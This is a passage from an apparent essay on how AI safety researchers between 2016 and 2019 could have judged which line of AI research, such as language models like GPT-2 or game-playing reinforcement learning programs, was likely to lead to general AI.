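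The rule that fitted the evidence of 2016 was to move researchers to a method that succeeds at several unrelated tasks with little redesign. GPT-2 met that condition even more clearly, because it needed no redesign at all. Capsule networks, which Hinton promoted in 2017, would not have met it. They attracted wide attention, but their best results were on small image tests, and they never replaced the usual designs.

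The rule was less helpful for choosing among kinds of deep learning. In January 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and in April an OpenAI program beat the world champions at *Dota 2*. Both had practised extensively by reinforcement learning. A reasonable person could have expected general AI to come from such programs and spent two years studying them while language models advanced. Dividing the work between game-playing programs and language models would have been safer.

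In 2019 it was still reasonable for safety researchers not to know whether deep learning would lead to general AI. Bengio and most of the researchers in the survey did not know either. But this uncertainty was a weaker defence than in 2016 for an organisation that did no work on neural networks, because deep learning now looked more likely to lead there and a suitable model was free to download. It had also become harder to accuse the whole field of slowness, since safety teams at two of the leading laboratories were by then training networks themselves.
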